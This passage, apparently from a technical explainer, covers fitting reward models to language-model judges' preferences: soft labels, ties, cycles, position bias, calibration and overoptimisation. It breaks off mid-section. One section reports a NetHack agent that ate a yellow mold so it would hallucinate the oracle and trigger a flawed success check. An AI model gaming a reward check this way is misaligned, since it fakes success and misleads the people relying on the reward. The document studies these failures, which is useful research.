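# Soft labels, ties and intransitive judgements when fitting rewards to language-model preferences

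## How does a language model's choice become a reward?

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts to receive more of it. Its policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. Some tasks have an obvious reward, such as the points in an arcade game. Nobody has a formula for the quality of a chat reply, or for promising play in a large adventure game, but people can usually tell which of two examples is better. Engineers therefore collect comparisons and fit a reward model to them, a function that gives each output a number. They then train the policy to produce outputs that score highly.

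People used to make the comparisons, but many now come from a language model, the judge, which reads two outputs and picks one. A judge can also give a probability instead of a choice, decline to choose, or pick A over B, B over C and then C over A, which no ranking can satisfy. Whoever fits the reward model must decide how to handle each case. These decisions change the fitted reward, and the changes matter most on rare outputs with very high scores, because training steers the policy towards them.

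### Where the practice came from

Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives as the method's main reference a 2017 study by Christiano and colleagues, in which people chose between clips of agents playing Atari games and a reward model learned from their choices. Researchers began applying the idea to language models in 2019. In 2022, OpenAI's InstructGPT set what became the standard recipe, which is to teach the language model to follow instructions, fit a reward model to human comparisons, then optimise the language model against that reward model. The same year, Anthropic used a language model to make some of the comparisons in its work on Constitutional AI, asking it which of two replies better fitted a written principle.

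Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, then compared AI and human labels directly. Human raters preferred summaries from a policy trained on AI labels to those of the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 73% for a policy trained on human labels. Raters split evenly between the two trained policies. The experiment covers only one family of models, Google's PaLM 2, but it made a strong case for AI labels, since Lee, Phatale and colleagues also estimated that they cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

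### From two outputs to a label

*Motif* (Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues, 2023) used Llama 2 70B, a chat model from Meta, as a judge to train an agent for the dungeon game NetHack. The judge compared the short text messages that the game shows on 10% to 20% of its screens. The researchers let an existing agent play, drew 500,000 pairs of messages from its games, and gave each pair to the model. The prompt told the model to act as an honest judge of good play, recall what it knew about NetHack, favour agents that raise the score, analyse both messages, and finish with 1, 2 or None.

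In one pair, Llama 2 compared "There is a staircase up here. You see here an orcish helm." with "It's solid stone." It wrote that a staircase suggests a way deeper into the dungeon and that a helmet helps in combat, found nothing useful in the stone, and answered 1, meaning the first. The reasoning is shaky, since a staircase up leads away from the depths. A short program then searched the text for the answer and stored only that with the pair, so the reasoning plays no part in fitting the reward.

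Llama 2 answered None when it compared an empty message with "It's solid stone." The researchers also recorded a tie, without querying the model, whenever the two messages were identical, as they were in roughly 5% to 10% of pairs.

For a chat assistant, the outputs are two replies to the same user. Lee and colleagues put the conversation and both replies into the judge's prompt, then recorded the probabilities it gave to "1" and "2" as the next token instead of using a written verdict. They repeated the query with the replies in the opposite order, because position can affect the answer, and averaged the results. The label might be 0.6 for one reply and 0.4 for the other. This is a soft label, unlike the 1 for the staircase, which is a hard label.

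### From labels to a reward

A label describes a pair, whereas a reward belongs to one output. The usual bridge is the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that each output has a reward r and that

P(1 over 2) = σ(r₁ − r₂), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. A reward gap of 0 gives 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Conversely, the gap equals the log-odds of the probability p, log(p / (1 − p)), so a probability of 0.6 corresponds to a gap of 0.41 and a probability of 0.99 to a gap of 4.60.

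The fit looks for rewards that make these probabilities agree with the labels. Write y for the label of the first output. The cross-entropy loss on one pair is

loss = −y log σ(r₁ − r₂) − (1 − y) log σ(r₂ − r₁),

and training adjusts the reward model to lower the average loss over all pairs. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is simply σ(r₁ − r₂) − y, the model's probability minus the label. Suppose that the two NetHack messages start with equal rewards. The model's probability is 0.5, the label is 1, and the slope of −0.5 pushes the staircase up and the stone down. At a gap of 3 the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.05, and the slope, now about −0.05, still pushes the same way. With a label of 0.6 the push would have stopped at 0.41.

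The four kinds of verdict differ in the gap that they imply:

| Verdict | Example | Label for the first output | Gap that minimises the loss on this pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare choice | Staircase message over "It's solid stone." | 1 | None: the loss keeps falling as the gap grows |
| Probability | One chat reply over another, with probability 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| Tie | Empty message against "It's solid stone." | 0.5 | 0 |
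| Choice that closes a cycle | C over A, after A over B and B over C | 1 | None, and the three gaps sum to zero, so they cannot all be positive |

The 0.5 for a tie is a convention. Klissarov and colleagues wrote their loss for None as the logarithm of the geometric mean of the two probabilities, which is equivalent to giving each message half a vote. Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, treated ties the same way for an agent that looks for cheese in a maze. They drew the mazes and the agent's paths as text and had GPT-4 Turbo compare about 1,800 pairs of attempts, each in both orders. GPT-4 Turbo reported indifference in only about 1% of cases, but averaging two opposite choices also gives 0.5. The same label can therefore come from a judge that rates two attempts equally good or from one that always picks whichever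 comes second.

A model that gives each output a single score cannot represent cycles. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026), a survey of preference learning, identifies two approximations in the standard method. The first is converting pairwise verdicts into single scores, which discards anything in the verdicts that a single scale cannot express. The second is assuming that a reward model fitted to a finite set of outputs will score new ones correctly.

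### Only the gaps mean anything

The Bradley–Terry probability depends only on the difference between two rewards, so adding 100 to both changes neither the probability nor the loss. In chat data, the judge compares replies to the same prompt, so a different constant could be added to the rewards for each prompt without changing the loss. A reward of 5 for a reply about tax law and 2 for a limerick therefore doesn't mean the tax reply is better. These constants are harmless in the usual training of a chat model, which compares replies to the same prompt.

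Adding a constant to every reward can change how the NetHack agent plays, because the agent collects a reward at each step until it dies. A positive constant encourages it to stay alive, and a negative one penalizes a long life. The judge's preferences don't determine which constant is right, so Klissarov and colleagues chose one by hand. Before giving the fitted rewards to the agent, they shifted and scaled them to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then set everything below the median to zero. They also divided each reward by the cube of the number of times its message had appeared in the episode, so a message's second appearance earned an eighth as much as its first.

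### From a reward to a policy

Klissarov and colleagues trained the agent on the edited reward with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely in small steps. To their surprise, an agent trained only on the judge-based reward reached a higher game score than one trained on the score itself. It fought more monsters and lived longer, whereas the score-trained agent rushed down into levels it could not survive.

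A second experiment went less well. The agent had to find the oracle, a character deep in the dungeon, and received both the judge-based reward and a bonus from the game for success. It succeeded in about 30% of attempts, but almost never by going down. Instead, it learned to kill a yellow mold and eat the corpse, which made it hallucinate until a nearby monster looked like the oracle and the game gave it the bonus. The game's check for success was flawed, but an agent trained on the bonus alone never found the flaw. The exploit emerged only when the two rewards were combined, so it cannot be blamed on the judge-based reward alone. The result did depend heavily on the wording of the judge's prompt. With a reworded prompt of nearly the same meaning, the agent learned to descend and look for the real oracle.

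The training loop for a chat model is shorter. The model writes a reply, the reward model scores the whole reply, and the update makes high-scoring replies more likely while penalising departures from the reference policy, which is the model that optimisation started from.

### Judge-based rewards in 2026

Fitted reward models are now one of several sources of reward. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), an overview of the field, lists them alongside automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct, and judges whose scores serve directly as the reward. Lee and colleagues tried direct scoring early. Their judge rated each reply from 1 to 10 during training, and 60% of the time human raters preferred the resulting summaries to summaries from training with a reward model fitted to a same-sized judge's preferences. Direct scoring has since spread to more unusual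 tasks. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes a system that learns to predict how a computer screen will change after a click, with a judge's score of each prediction as its reward.

Comparisons are still widely used. *RRC* (2026) uses the same 40,500 preference examples to train reward models that return a number and judges that generate a verdict, then uses both to train a chat model. In *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026), a language model compares two paths through a small grid and may answer "Both are equally good". Early judges expressed a preference through the probability of a single token, but Lambert reports that judges now more commonly explain their reasoning and then select an answer.

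He also offers the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, and AI labels are the reverse. Noise tends to average out over many pairs, but a bias that runs through all the labels carries over into the reward.

### Why accuracy on typical pairs is not enough

Engineers usually test a reward model on pairs that they held back from training. One test measures how often the model ranks a pair the same way as the label. A finer test checks calibration, which is whether the model's predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. If the model is calibrated, the first output wins in 80% of the pairs where the model gives it a probability of 0.8, which corresponds to a reward gap of 1.39. Engineers can test a judge's own probabilities in the same way, for example against human choices. The results of either test on one set of pairs may not hold for another.

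Optimisation selects a different set of outputs from a random sample. Suppose that a reward model scores 999 in every 1,000 outputs correctly but gives the remaining one, a mediocre output, a score far above all the others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain an overrated output, so the model ranks at least 99.8% of typical pairs correctly. Best-of-n sampling, a simple kind of optimisation, draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest fitted reward. With 1,000 draws, there is a 63% chance that the sample includes an overrated output, which is then selected. With 5,000 draws, the chance is above 99%. A calibration test on all pairs together would barely detect the fault, unless it examined the pairs with the largest reward gaps separately.

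The overrated output in this example is extreme, meaning that its fitted reward is unusually high and it is rare under the policy that produced the training pairs. Few labels therefore constrain its reward, which comes mostly from features it shares with outputs that have more labels. Selecting for high fitted reward then favours outputs whose rewards are overestimated. In NetHack, Klissarov and colleagues noticed that their judge tended to prefer longer messages, a bias that could carry over to any long message the agent encountered. Their list of about twenty messages with the highest fitted rewards includes "It's a wall", although most of the list is sensible, such as messages about doors opening and monsters dying.

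Training a policy adds a further difficulty because the policy's replies change as it learns. Lee and colleagues call a reward model "stale" once those replies are unlike the ones in its training pairs. Small changes may be enough to cause this, since *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that even slight rewording creates a sequence that was probably not in the reward model's training data, and that scores can shift substantially as a result.

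Overoptimisation occurs when the fitted reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure falls. Lambert recounts an early test for it by Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022. They split a set of comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half, trained a policy against one model and tracked the policy's score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the model used for training stopped carrying over to the held-out one. The test showed a stall in the second fitted reward but did not measure a fall in quality. It was also lenient, because an error common to both halves of the data would have raised both scores.

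## What do a judge's token probabilities measure?

A soft label usually comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to two tokens at the end of its prompt. These probabilities describe the judge's behaviour exactly, but they match human preferences only if the judge is calibrated. Recent measurements show that many judges are overconfident.

### From two tokens to one label

The prompt that Lee and colleagues used ends with words such as "Preferred Response=". The language model then assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the engineer reads the log-probabilities of "1" and "2". Suppose they are −0.33 and −2.53, which correspond to probabilities of 0.72 and 0.08. The remaining 0.20 belongs to other tokens, such as "Both". A softmax over the two log-probabilities ignores this remainder and rescales the other two probabilities to sum to 1, giving 0.72 / (0.72 + 0.08) = 0.90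 for the first output.

The two log-probabilities differ by 2.20, which is the log-odds of 0.90 and therefore the target gap, the reward gap that the fit aims for. Rescaling discards the two tokens' total probability. Probabilities of 0.009 and 0.001 also give a label of 0.90, even though that judge would almost always have written something else. Storing the total alongside the label makes such cases easy to find.

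### Swapping the order

Suppose a judge gives output A a probability of 0.95 when it comes first and 0.15 when it comes second. The judge strongly favours whichever output comes first, with probability 0.95 in one order and 0.85 in the other. But A's average is 0.55, for a target gap of 0.20, which looks like a near tie.

The 0.55 also depends on averaging probabilities rather than log-odds. If position adds a constant to the log-odds of the first output, then A's log-odds of 2.94 when first and −1.73 when second consist of a preference of 0.60 plus or minus a position effect of 2.34. Averaging the log-odds removes the position effect and gives a probability of 0.65, with a target gap three times as large as the one from 0.55. Two numbers can't show whether the position effect is constant, but an engineer who keeps both can see that the judge's preference changed with the order, which the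 average hides.

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) uses the averaged probability to decide which verdicts to accept. It abstains when the average is near 0.5, which is reasonable whether the call is close or position drove the choice. In a reward fit, however, an average of 0.55 pulls the two rewards together, even if one output is much better.

Swapping the order of the outputs does not remove biases that depend on the outputs themselves, such as a preference for longer answers. Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, tested 50 openly available judges on eight benchmarks. Averaging over both orders raised mean agreement with human labels from 57.7% to 62.5%. But on the adversarial part of LLMBar, where the answer that looks better is worse, agreement fell from 48.3% to 45.6% because position bias had been partly masking the bias towards longer answers.

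They also trained a small classifier on the judges' internal activations, using human labels. It reached 84.6% on the same adversarial pairs, and 68.6% after they removed the influence of length and other surface features. The activations therefore held information about quality that the verdict tokens did not reflect.

### Three meanings of 0.7

A label of 0.7 could be the share of people who would prefer the first output. If one draft of an email is warm and the other brisk, seven readers in ten might choose the warm one. Such disagreement is common. In MT-Bench, a collection of chat replies with several human verdicts per pair, the verdicts were unanimous on only 1,132 of 1,814 pairs (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025, *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*).

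A probability of 0.7 could also be the judge's chance of being right about a fact. If two replies give different years for a treaty, and one year is correct, every reader who looks it up will choose the same reply. The share of informed readers who prefer a given reply is then 0 or 1, so the 0.7 describes the judge's uncertainty.

A probability of 0.7 could also be a repeat rate, meaning that the judge would choose the first output in seven runs out of ten. The token probability equals this rate by construction if the judge answers without reasoning, samples from its unaltered probabilities and uses only the two permitted tokens. A judge that always picks the longer reply has a repeat rate of 1, even if nobody agrees with its choices.

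The label used to fit a reward should predict the choices of the people whose preferences the reward should represent. For the emails, that label is the share of readers who prefer the first one. For the treaty, the probability that the first reply is correct works if readers check the date, since the first reply should then win about 70% of all pairs labelled 0.7. That probability still understates the gap on any single pair, because the correct reply would win every time. A repeat rate is the right target only for copying the judge, biases included, and anyone with another aim has to check it against human choices first.

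### How reasoning changes the final token

To make the judge reason first, Lee and colleagues asked for a rationale, added it to the prompt, and only then read the two token probabilities. Reasoning consistently improved agreement with human preferences in their tests. By the time the judge reaches the final token, however, the rationale has usually settled on a winner, and the token mostly repeats that conclusion. Its probability is conditional on one piece of reasoning, r, whereas the judge's overall probability is an average over all the reasoning it might have produced:

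P(1) = Σᵣ P(r) · P(1 | r).

Suppose that seven rationales in ten lead the judge to a final probability of 0.98 for the first output, while the other three lead to 0.02. Sampling one rationale gives a target gap of +3.89 or −3.89. Averaging the probabilities over all ten gives 0.69, for a gap of 0.81. A soft label taken after one rationale can therefore be almost as extreme as a hard label, and the sign of the gap depends on which rationale the judge wrote.

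Wang and colleagues measured this sharpening by the standard deviation of the verdict distribution, with the options scaled from 0 to 1. When GPT-4o chose between two replies from RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs, the average standard deviation was 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. With two options, the standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), so 0.002 corresponds to a probability of about 0.999996 and a target gap of more than 12. The average for Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller model, fell proportionally less, from 0.318 to 0.215.

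Sampling several rationales restores the variation between them. *Joint Consistency* (2026), which presents a method for choosing among several answers to a problem, defines the preference probability as the expectation of the judge's stated probability over its possible responses. A version that takes less computation counts the judge's verdicts. Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Reward Models*, note that vote counts can supply preference probabilities. They found that a majority vote over 32 rationales raised accuracy by 1.6 percentage points on UltraFeedback, a set of general instruction-following comparisons, and by 3.8 points on RewardBench.

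Vote counts give a coarse estimate of the repeat rate, with a standard error of 0.08 for 32 votes and a true rate of 0.7. A unanimous vote gives a label of 1, which no finite reward gap can match. Adding half a vote to each side turns 32–0 into a label of 0.985, or a gap of 4.2. More samples make the estimate more precise, but they don't correct an error that appears in every rationale.

### Does the full distribution give better verdicts?

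Wang and colleagues tested whether a judge's full token distribution predicts human preferences better than its most likely token. They compared the mode (the most likely answer) with the mean, which weights each possible answer by its probability. The judges were GPT-4o and three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all used without additional training. Each judge scored replies separately, scored two replies together, and chose between two replies, in each case with and without writing a short explanation first. A judgement earned one point for the correct winner and half a point for a tie.

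The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons. The results for choosing between two replies on RewardBench show how much the effect of reasoning depended on the judge:

| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mean, with reasoning | Mode, without | Mean, without |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o | 88.4% | 88.6% | 89.7% | 90.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.9% | 74.2% | 58.9% | 68.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 56.3% | 63.9% | 53.8% | 59.1% |
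| Prometheus-2-7B | 59.6% | 69.7% | 48.2% | 48.8% |

In this format, the mode and mean differ only in how they combine the two orders. The mode converts each order's probability into a choice, so 0.95 and 0.15 become one vote for A and one for B, which is a tie. The mean averages the probabilities to 0.55, which favours A. The gains in the table therefore come from pairs where the judge's choice changed with the order, and they show that the stronger of two conflicting preferences is often right. But accuracy treats all values above 0.5 the same, so it doesn't measure whether 0.55 is the right value for a label.

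When replies were scored separately, the mean helped mainly by breaking ties. Using a scale of 1 to 9 without reasoning, Llama-3.1-8B gave both replies the same most likely score on 35% of RewardBench pairs. The better reply had the higher mean score in 69% of those pairs. Overall accuracy rose from 72.2% with the mode to 79.3% with the mean.

Wang and colleagues also measured the squared difference between the predicted preference and the average human verdict, which penalises misplaced confidence. When GPT-4o scored MT-Bench responses separately and without reasoning, this error was 0.145 using the mode of its score distribution and 0.097 using the mean. This is better evidence than accuracy for using the probabilities as labels.

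When the judges gave scores, reasoning hurt accuracy more often than it helped. With the mean, accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 comparisons. When the judges had to choose between two replies, the smaller models generally needed reasoning. Mahan and colleagues saw a similar benefit with Llama-3.1-8B, whose accuracy on UltraFeedback rose from 52.3% to 67.8% with reasoning, although the reasoning version also had 32 votes. Wang and colleagues tried only one reasoning prompt per format and didn't average over many rationales. They measured the judge's accuracy but didn't train a policy on the resulting labels, so any benefit to a trained policy remains an inference.

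### How well calibrated are judges on preferences?

The usual summary of calibration is expected calibration error, where zero is perfect. To compute it, researchers sort pairs into bins by the judge's confidence in its choice. For each bin, they take the absolute difference between the average confidence and the share of choices that match the human label. They then average these differences, weighting each bin by the number of pairs in it.

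*Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) applied this and four other calibration measures to 14 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4, on JudgeBench, where one answer in each pair is objectively correct. The results therefore show how well a judge's confidence matches its chance of being right, and have little bearing on how people divide over matters of taste.

Badshah and colleagues tested four open judges against human preferences, using 2,000 pairs sampled from each of three benchmarks. On Chatbot Arena, where users compare replies to their own questions, Qwen2.5-7B had a calibration error of 0.218 with each pair shown in one order and 0.138 after averaging over both orders. For Llama-3.1-70B, the error fell from 0.138 to 0.112. Averaging helped in all 12 combinations of judge and benchmark, but a sizeable error usually remained. The researchers excluded pairs that people had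 called a tie, so these figures don't cover the cases where a label near 0.5 would be most appropriate.

A judge can also write its confidence as a number. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) asked the judge for the probability that A was better than B. The average bin error was 0.12, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. Written confidence also had a lower calibration error than the order-averaged probabilities in 7 of the 12 combinations that Badshah and colleagues tested.

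Despite that result, the written numbers were no better than chance at separating correct verdicts from errors. A judge that is right 75% of the time and always reports 0.75 is perfectly calibrated, but its reports don't help identify which verdicts are correct. Used as soft labels, they would give every pair the same target gap of 1.10 in favour of the chosen output. The order-averaged token probabilities did distinguish correct verdicts from errors, so correcting their scale is more promising than replacing them with written confidence of this kind.

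### Correcting the scale

Platt scaling is a common correction. It replaces each probability p with

p′ = σ(a · logit(p) + b),

where logit(p) is the log-odds of p. The engineer chooses a and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss on a sample of pairs with human labels. Because the target reward gap is the log-odds, the correction simply multiplies the gap by a and adds b. An overconfident judge needs a slope a below 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0, the effect is:

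| Original label | Original gap | Corrected gap | Corrected label |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.30 | 0.91 |
| 0.9999 | 9.21 | 4.61 | 0.99 |

This slope would suit a judge whose choices are right 75% of the time when its label is 0.90 and 91% of the time when its label is 0.99. It shrinks the largest gaps most in absolute terms, so a reward model is less likely to learn very large differences from a few overconfident verdicts.

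The constant b can correct a fixed advantage for the first position. In the earlier example, b = −2.34 with a = 1 would give the same preference in both orders. After averaging the orders, b should normally be zero, because otherwise swapping the labels A and B would change the corrected preference. With b = 0, the method is also called temperature scaling, with temperature 1/a.

A single slope can work well on data similar to the sample it was fitted to. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) multiplies the difference between a judge's two scores by a slope, then applies the logistic function. It fits a separate slope to human choices for each combination of judge and dataset, and the resulting probabilities were approximately calibrated for most combinations.

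When b = 0, scaling by a positive slope can't reverse a wrong preference. If a judge gives 0.99 to a bad reply because it is long, scaling lowers the label to 0.91, which still favours the bad reply. It also lowers a well-founded 0.99 by the same amount. Scaling doesn't change how often the judge picks the right winner, because every label stays on the same side of 0.5.

The right slope may also differ between tasks. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, tested 13 judges on eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summarisation and code. Platt scaling fitted on one task did harm in 34% of transfers to another. Temperature scaling with just 16 labels from the new task did harm in 9%. The judges estimated whether single answers were correct, so the rates may differ for preferences between two replies. Each transfer also had only 24 test items. Afrin and Shihab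 also proved that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples alone. An engineer who fits one reward model to code, summaries and casual chat therefore needs some human comparisons from each, and may need another correction for the outputs that optimisation later selects.

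## What changes when a reward model learns from probabilities instead of choices?

A soft label sets a finite target for the gap between two rewards. With a hard label the target is unbounded, so the size of the fitted gap depends on how long training runs and on what limits its growth. The two kinds of label often lead to similar rankings of typical pairs but can lead to very different rewards at the top of the scale.

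### Where the fit settles

Write g for the reward gap and p for the label. The derivative of log σ(g) is 1 − σ(g), so the slope of the cross-entropy loss is

−p(1 − σ(g)) + (1 − p)σ(g) = σ(g) − p.

The loss has zero slope only where the reward gap g equals logit(p), the log-odds of the label p. Its second derivative, σ(g)(1 − σ(g)), is always positive, so this point is the only minimum. The target gap is 2.2 for a label of 0.9, 4.6 for 0.99 and 6.9 for 0.999.

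Small errors near certainty therefore have a large effect on the target reward gap. If a judge's probability is 0.999 when it should be 0.99, the error is less than one percentage point, but it raises the target gap by 2.3, about as much as moving from 0.5 to 0.91 would. The same error at 0.5 would move the gap by 0.04.

With a soft label, training also reduces a gap that has grown too large. For a label of 0.9 and a gap of 4.6, the slope is 0.99 − 0.90 = 0.09, so the gap shrinks. With a hard label of 1, training keeps widening the gap, though more and more slowly, so the final gap depends largely on when the engineer stops. If the gap starts at zero and follows the slope in small steps, it reaches 2.2 after about 10 units of training time, 4.6 after about 103 and 6.9 after about 1,005.

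Regularisation can stop the reward gap g from growing indefinitely. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)g² to the loss makes the gap settle where 1 − σ(g) = λg, which is 3.4 for λ = 0.01 and 5.2 for λ = 0.001. But the penalty is the same for every pair, so a narrow preference and a strong one end up with the same gap.

Hard labels give the reward gap between two outputs a finite target when they conflict. If output A beats output B in eight judgements out of ten, the loss is lowest at a gap of 1.39, the log-odds of 0.8. In text data, though, most pairs appear only once, and a large reward model can fit nearly every label separately.

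### What an unlimited gap does to the policy

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, followed this problem through to the trained policy. The usual objective is the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the reference policy. For two replies A and B, the policy that maximises this objective satisfies

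π(A) / π(B) = [π_ref(A) / π_ref(B)] · exp(g / τ).

Under Bradley–Terry, exp(g) equals the odds p / (1 − p), so optimisation multiplies the reference ratio by the odds raised to the power 1/τ. With τ = 1, a preference of 0.8 multiplies the ratio by 4. With τ = 0.5, a preference of 0.999 multiplies it by almost a million, so a reply that was a million times less likely than the other becomes about equally likely.

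If A always beats B, the target gap is infinite and the optimal policy gives B a probability of zero. Raising the penalty weight τ does not change this, because an infinite gap divided by any τ is still infinite. So the penalty becomes weaker as preferences become more certain.

Small samples make this worse. If 80% of readers prefer A, three randomly chosen readers will all pick A about half the time, and the data will then show a preference of 1. A label of 0.8 would have kept the multiplier finite. The near-certain labels that judges produce after reasoning offer much less protection, because a gap of 12, which the GPT-4o figures in the previous section imply, multiplies the ratio by more than 160,000 at τ = 1.

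This argument describes the optimum, which a fitted reward model rarely reaches. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues point out that reward models tend to underfit hard labels, and that regularisation helps keep their rewards finite. They consider this underfitting crucial for keeping the policy close to the reference. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) loses this protection because it trains the policy on the preference pairs without a separate reward model, using τ · log(π / π_ref) as the reward.

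Their alternative, identity preference optimisation (IPO), maximises the preference probability instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so the penalty remains effective even when every label is 0 or 1. They tested IPO on problems with only a handful of possible actions, so the evidence for their diagnosis is stronger than the evidence that IPO helps language models.

### Sampling a choice or taking the likelier one

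If a judge prefers the first output with probability p, an engineer can turn that into a hard label by drawing at random, choosing the first output with probability p, or by always recording the more likely answer. Asking the judge for one verdict at its normal sampling temperature resembles the random draw, while a temperature of zero gives the more likely answer.

A sampled label Y equals 1 with probability p, so its expected loss is

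E[−Y log σ(g) − (1 − Y) log σ(−g)] = −p log σ(g) − (1 − p) log σ(−g).

If choices are sampled from the model's probabilities, the expected loss equals the soft-label loss. Over 100 similar pairs with p = 0.51, sampling gives about 51 wins and 49 losses, for a target reward gap of 0.04. Always recording the more likely answer gives 100 wins, both for these pairs and for 100 pairs with p = 0.99, whose target gap should be 4.6.

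The equality holds on average over many draws. A single sampled label is still 0 or 1, and a model that memorises it will keep widening the gap between the two rewards. Sampling also adds noise with variance p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but about 0.01 at p = 0.99. A soft label removes this noise, so it helps most when p is near 0.5.

Taking the likelier answer as the label also removes the sampling noise, which helps with ranking, but it discards the size of the preference. At p = 0.7, a sampled label contradicts the judge's preference 30% of the time. Soft labels will therefore show a larger gain in accuracy when compared with sampled hard labels than when compared with the likelier answer.

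### Why finer labels should help

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback*, extended the equality to labels with any number of levels. Their one assumption is unbiasedness. For every pair, the label Z must on average equal the share of the population that prefers the first output:

E[Z | pair] = P(1 over 2).

Individual labels can be far from the true probability if their errors cancel on average. Suppose that 80% of people prefer the first output. A binary label satisfies the assumption if it is 1 with probability 0.8. If labels can also be 0.5, a label that is 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4 satisfies it too, because it also averages 0.8. Using the more likely answer as the label would give 1 every time, which breaks the assumption even when the judge's probabilities are perfect.

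Liu and colleagues then proved that any two unbiased labelling schemes give every reward model the same expected loss, because the loss is linear in the label, so only the label's average matters. With unlimited data, binary labels and exact probabilities would therefore favour the same rewards.

Finer labels have an advantage when data is limited. Liu and colleagues describe this advantage using Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of models can fit noise. The measure assigns each training pair a random sign, +1 or −1, and finds the reward model whose losses correlate best with the signs. If the best correlation is high whatever the signs, the class is flexible enough to find patterns that aren't there, and a model's training loss is a less reliable guide to its loss on new pairs.

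They proved that this complexity never increases when a finer label replaces a coarser one, provided the finer label equals the average of the coarser labels it replaces. The best alignment with the signs is a maximum over functions that are linear in the labels, so it is convex in the labels. By Jensen's inequality, averaging out the labels' randomness before taking the maximum cannot raise it. Exact probabilities therefore have the lowest complexity, binary labels have the highest, and other unbiased labels fall between them.

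The theorem compares limits on the error, so it doesn't show how much the error falls in practice. It also assumes that new pairs come from the same source as the training pairs, so it doesn't cover extrapolation to the outputs that optimisation finds.

The assumption fails if the judge is biased. If 60% of people prefer the first reply but the judge gives it 0.9 because it is longer, the target reward gap is 2.2 instead of 0.41. Hard labels sampled from the same judge lead to the same wrong gap, but with more noise. The theory supports using the judge's probabilities rather than samples from that judge, but it doesn't show that either is better than a sample of human choices. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that training on another model's predictions lowers variance but introduces whatever bias that model has.

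The bias can also change direction within one dataset. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a judge estimated the probability that individual answers were correct. It was slightly underconfident over the full training set, but on hard problems its average probability was 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were correct. A single correction for the whole set would have made one of these errors worse. The paper proposes recalibrating on about a hundred labelled answers to hard problems.

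### Testing the number of levels

Liu and colleagues tested their theory on about 77,000 preference pairs, using a 27-billion-parameter reward model in place of the population. They divided its reward gaps by 20/3 before converting them to probabilities, because the unscaled probabilities clustered near 1. After scaling, the most common labels were between 0.6 and 0.7, closer to the mild preferences in other datasets.

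They fitted two small reward models, based on Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, to four versions of the labels. One used the exact probabilities. The others rounded them at random, without bias, to five levels (0, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1), three levels (0, 0.5 and 1) or two. The binary labels were therefore sampled choices. The table gives average accuracy over five runs, on held-out pairs and on the different mix of tasks in RewardBench:

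| Labels | Llama, held-out | Llama, RewardBench | Gemma, held-out | Gemma, RewardBench |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Exact probability | 93.8% | 81.9% | 94.0% | 87.0% |
| Five levels | 93.7% | 81.0% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Three levels | 93.6% | 80.2% | 93.8% | 85.8% |
| Binary | 93.3% | 76.7% | 93.7% | 82.4% |

On held-out pairs, the differences between label types were about as small as the variation between runs. On RewardBench, exact probabilities beat binary labels by about 5 points, and adding a single middle level to the binary labels gave at least two-thirds of that gain. With hinge loss, which stops widening the reward gap once it reaches a set margin, exact probabilities beat binary labels on RewardBench by only 2.2 points for Llama.

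The model that supplied the labels led the RewardBench leaderboard at the time, so the small models may have scored better because they matched it more closely. The source of the labels was also unbiased by design, and engineers who use a language-model judge can't count on that.

A side experiment on ties shows that training on only the likelier answer can make reward gaps far too large. In its runs without ties, each label recorded only the likelier answer. The models ranked 92% and 94% of held-out pairs correctly, so an accuracy test would have passed both. But their cross-entropy against the exact probabilities was 1.04 for Llama and 6.48 for Gemma, both worse than the 0.69 from giving every output the same reward. Gemma's loss implies gaps of roughly 20 on pairs where the exact probabilities correspond to gaps of about 1.

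### Does the trained policy improve?

Better probabilities don't guarantee a better policy. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) compared three ways of training a small model, PaLM 2-XS, on verdicts from the same larger judge, PaLM 2-L. The researchers averaged the judge's token probabilities over both orders of the answers, then used the averages either directly as soft labels or as hard labels recording which answer was more likely.

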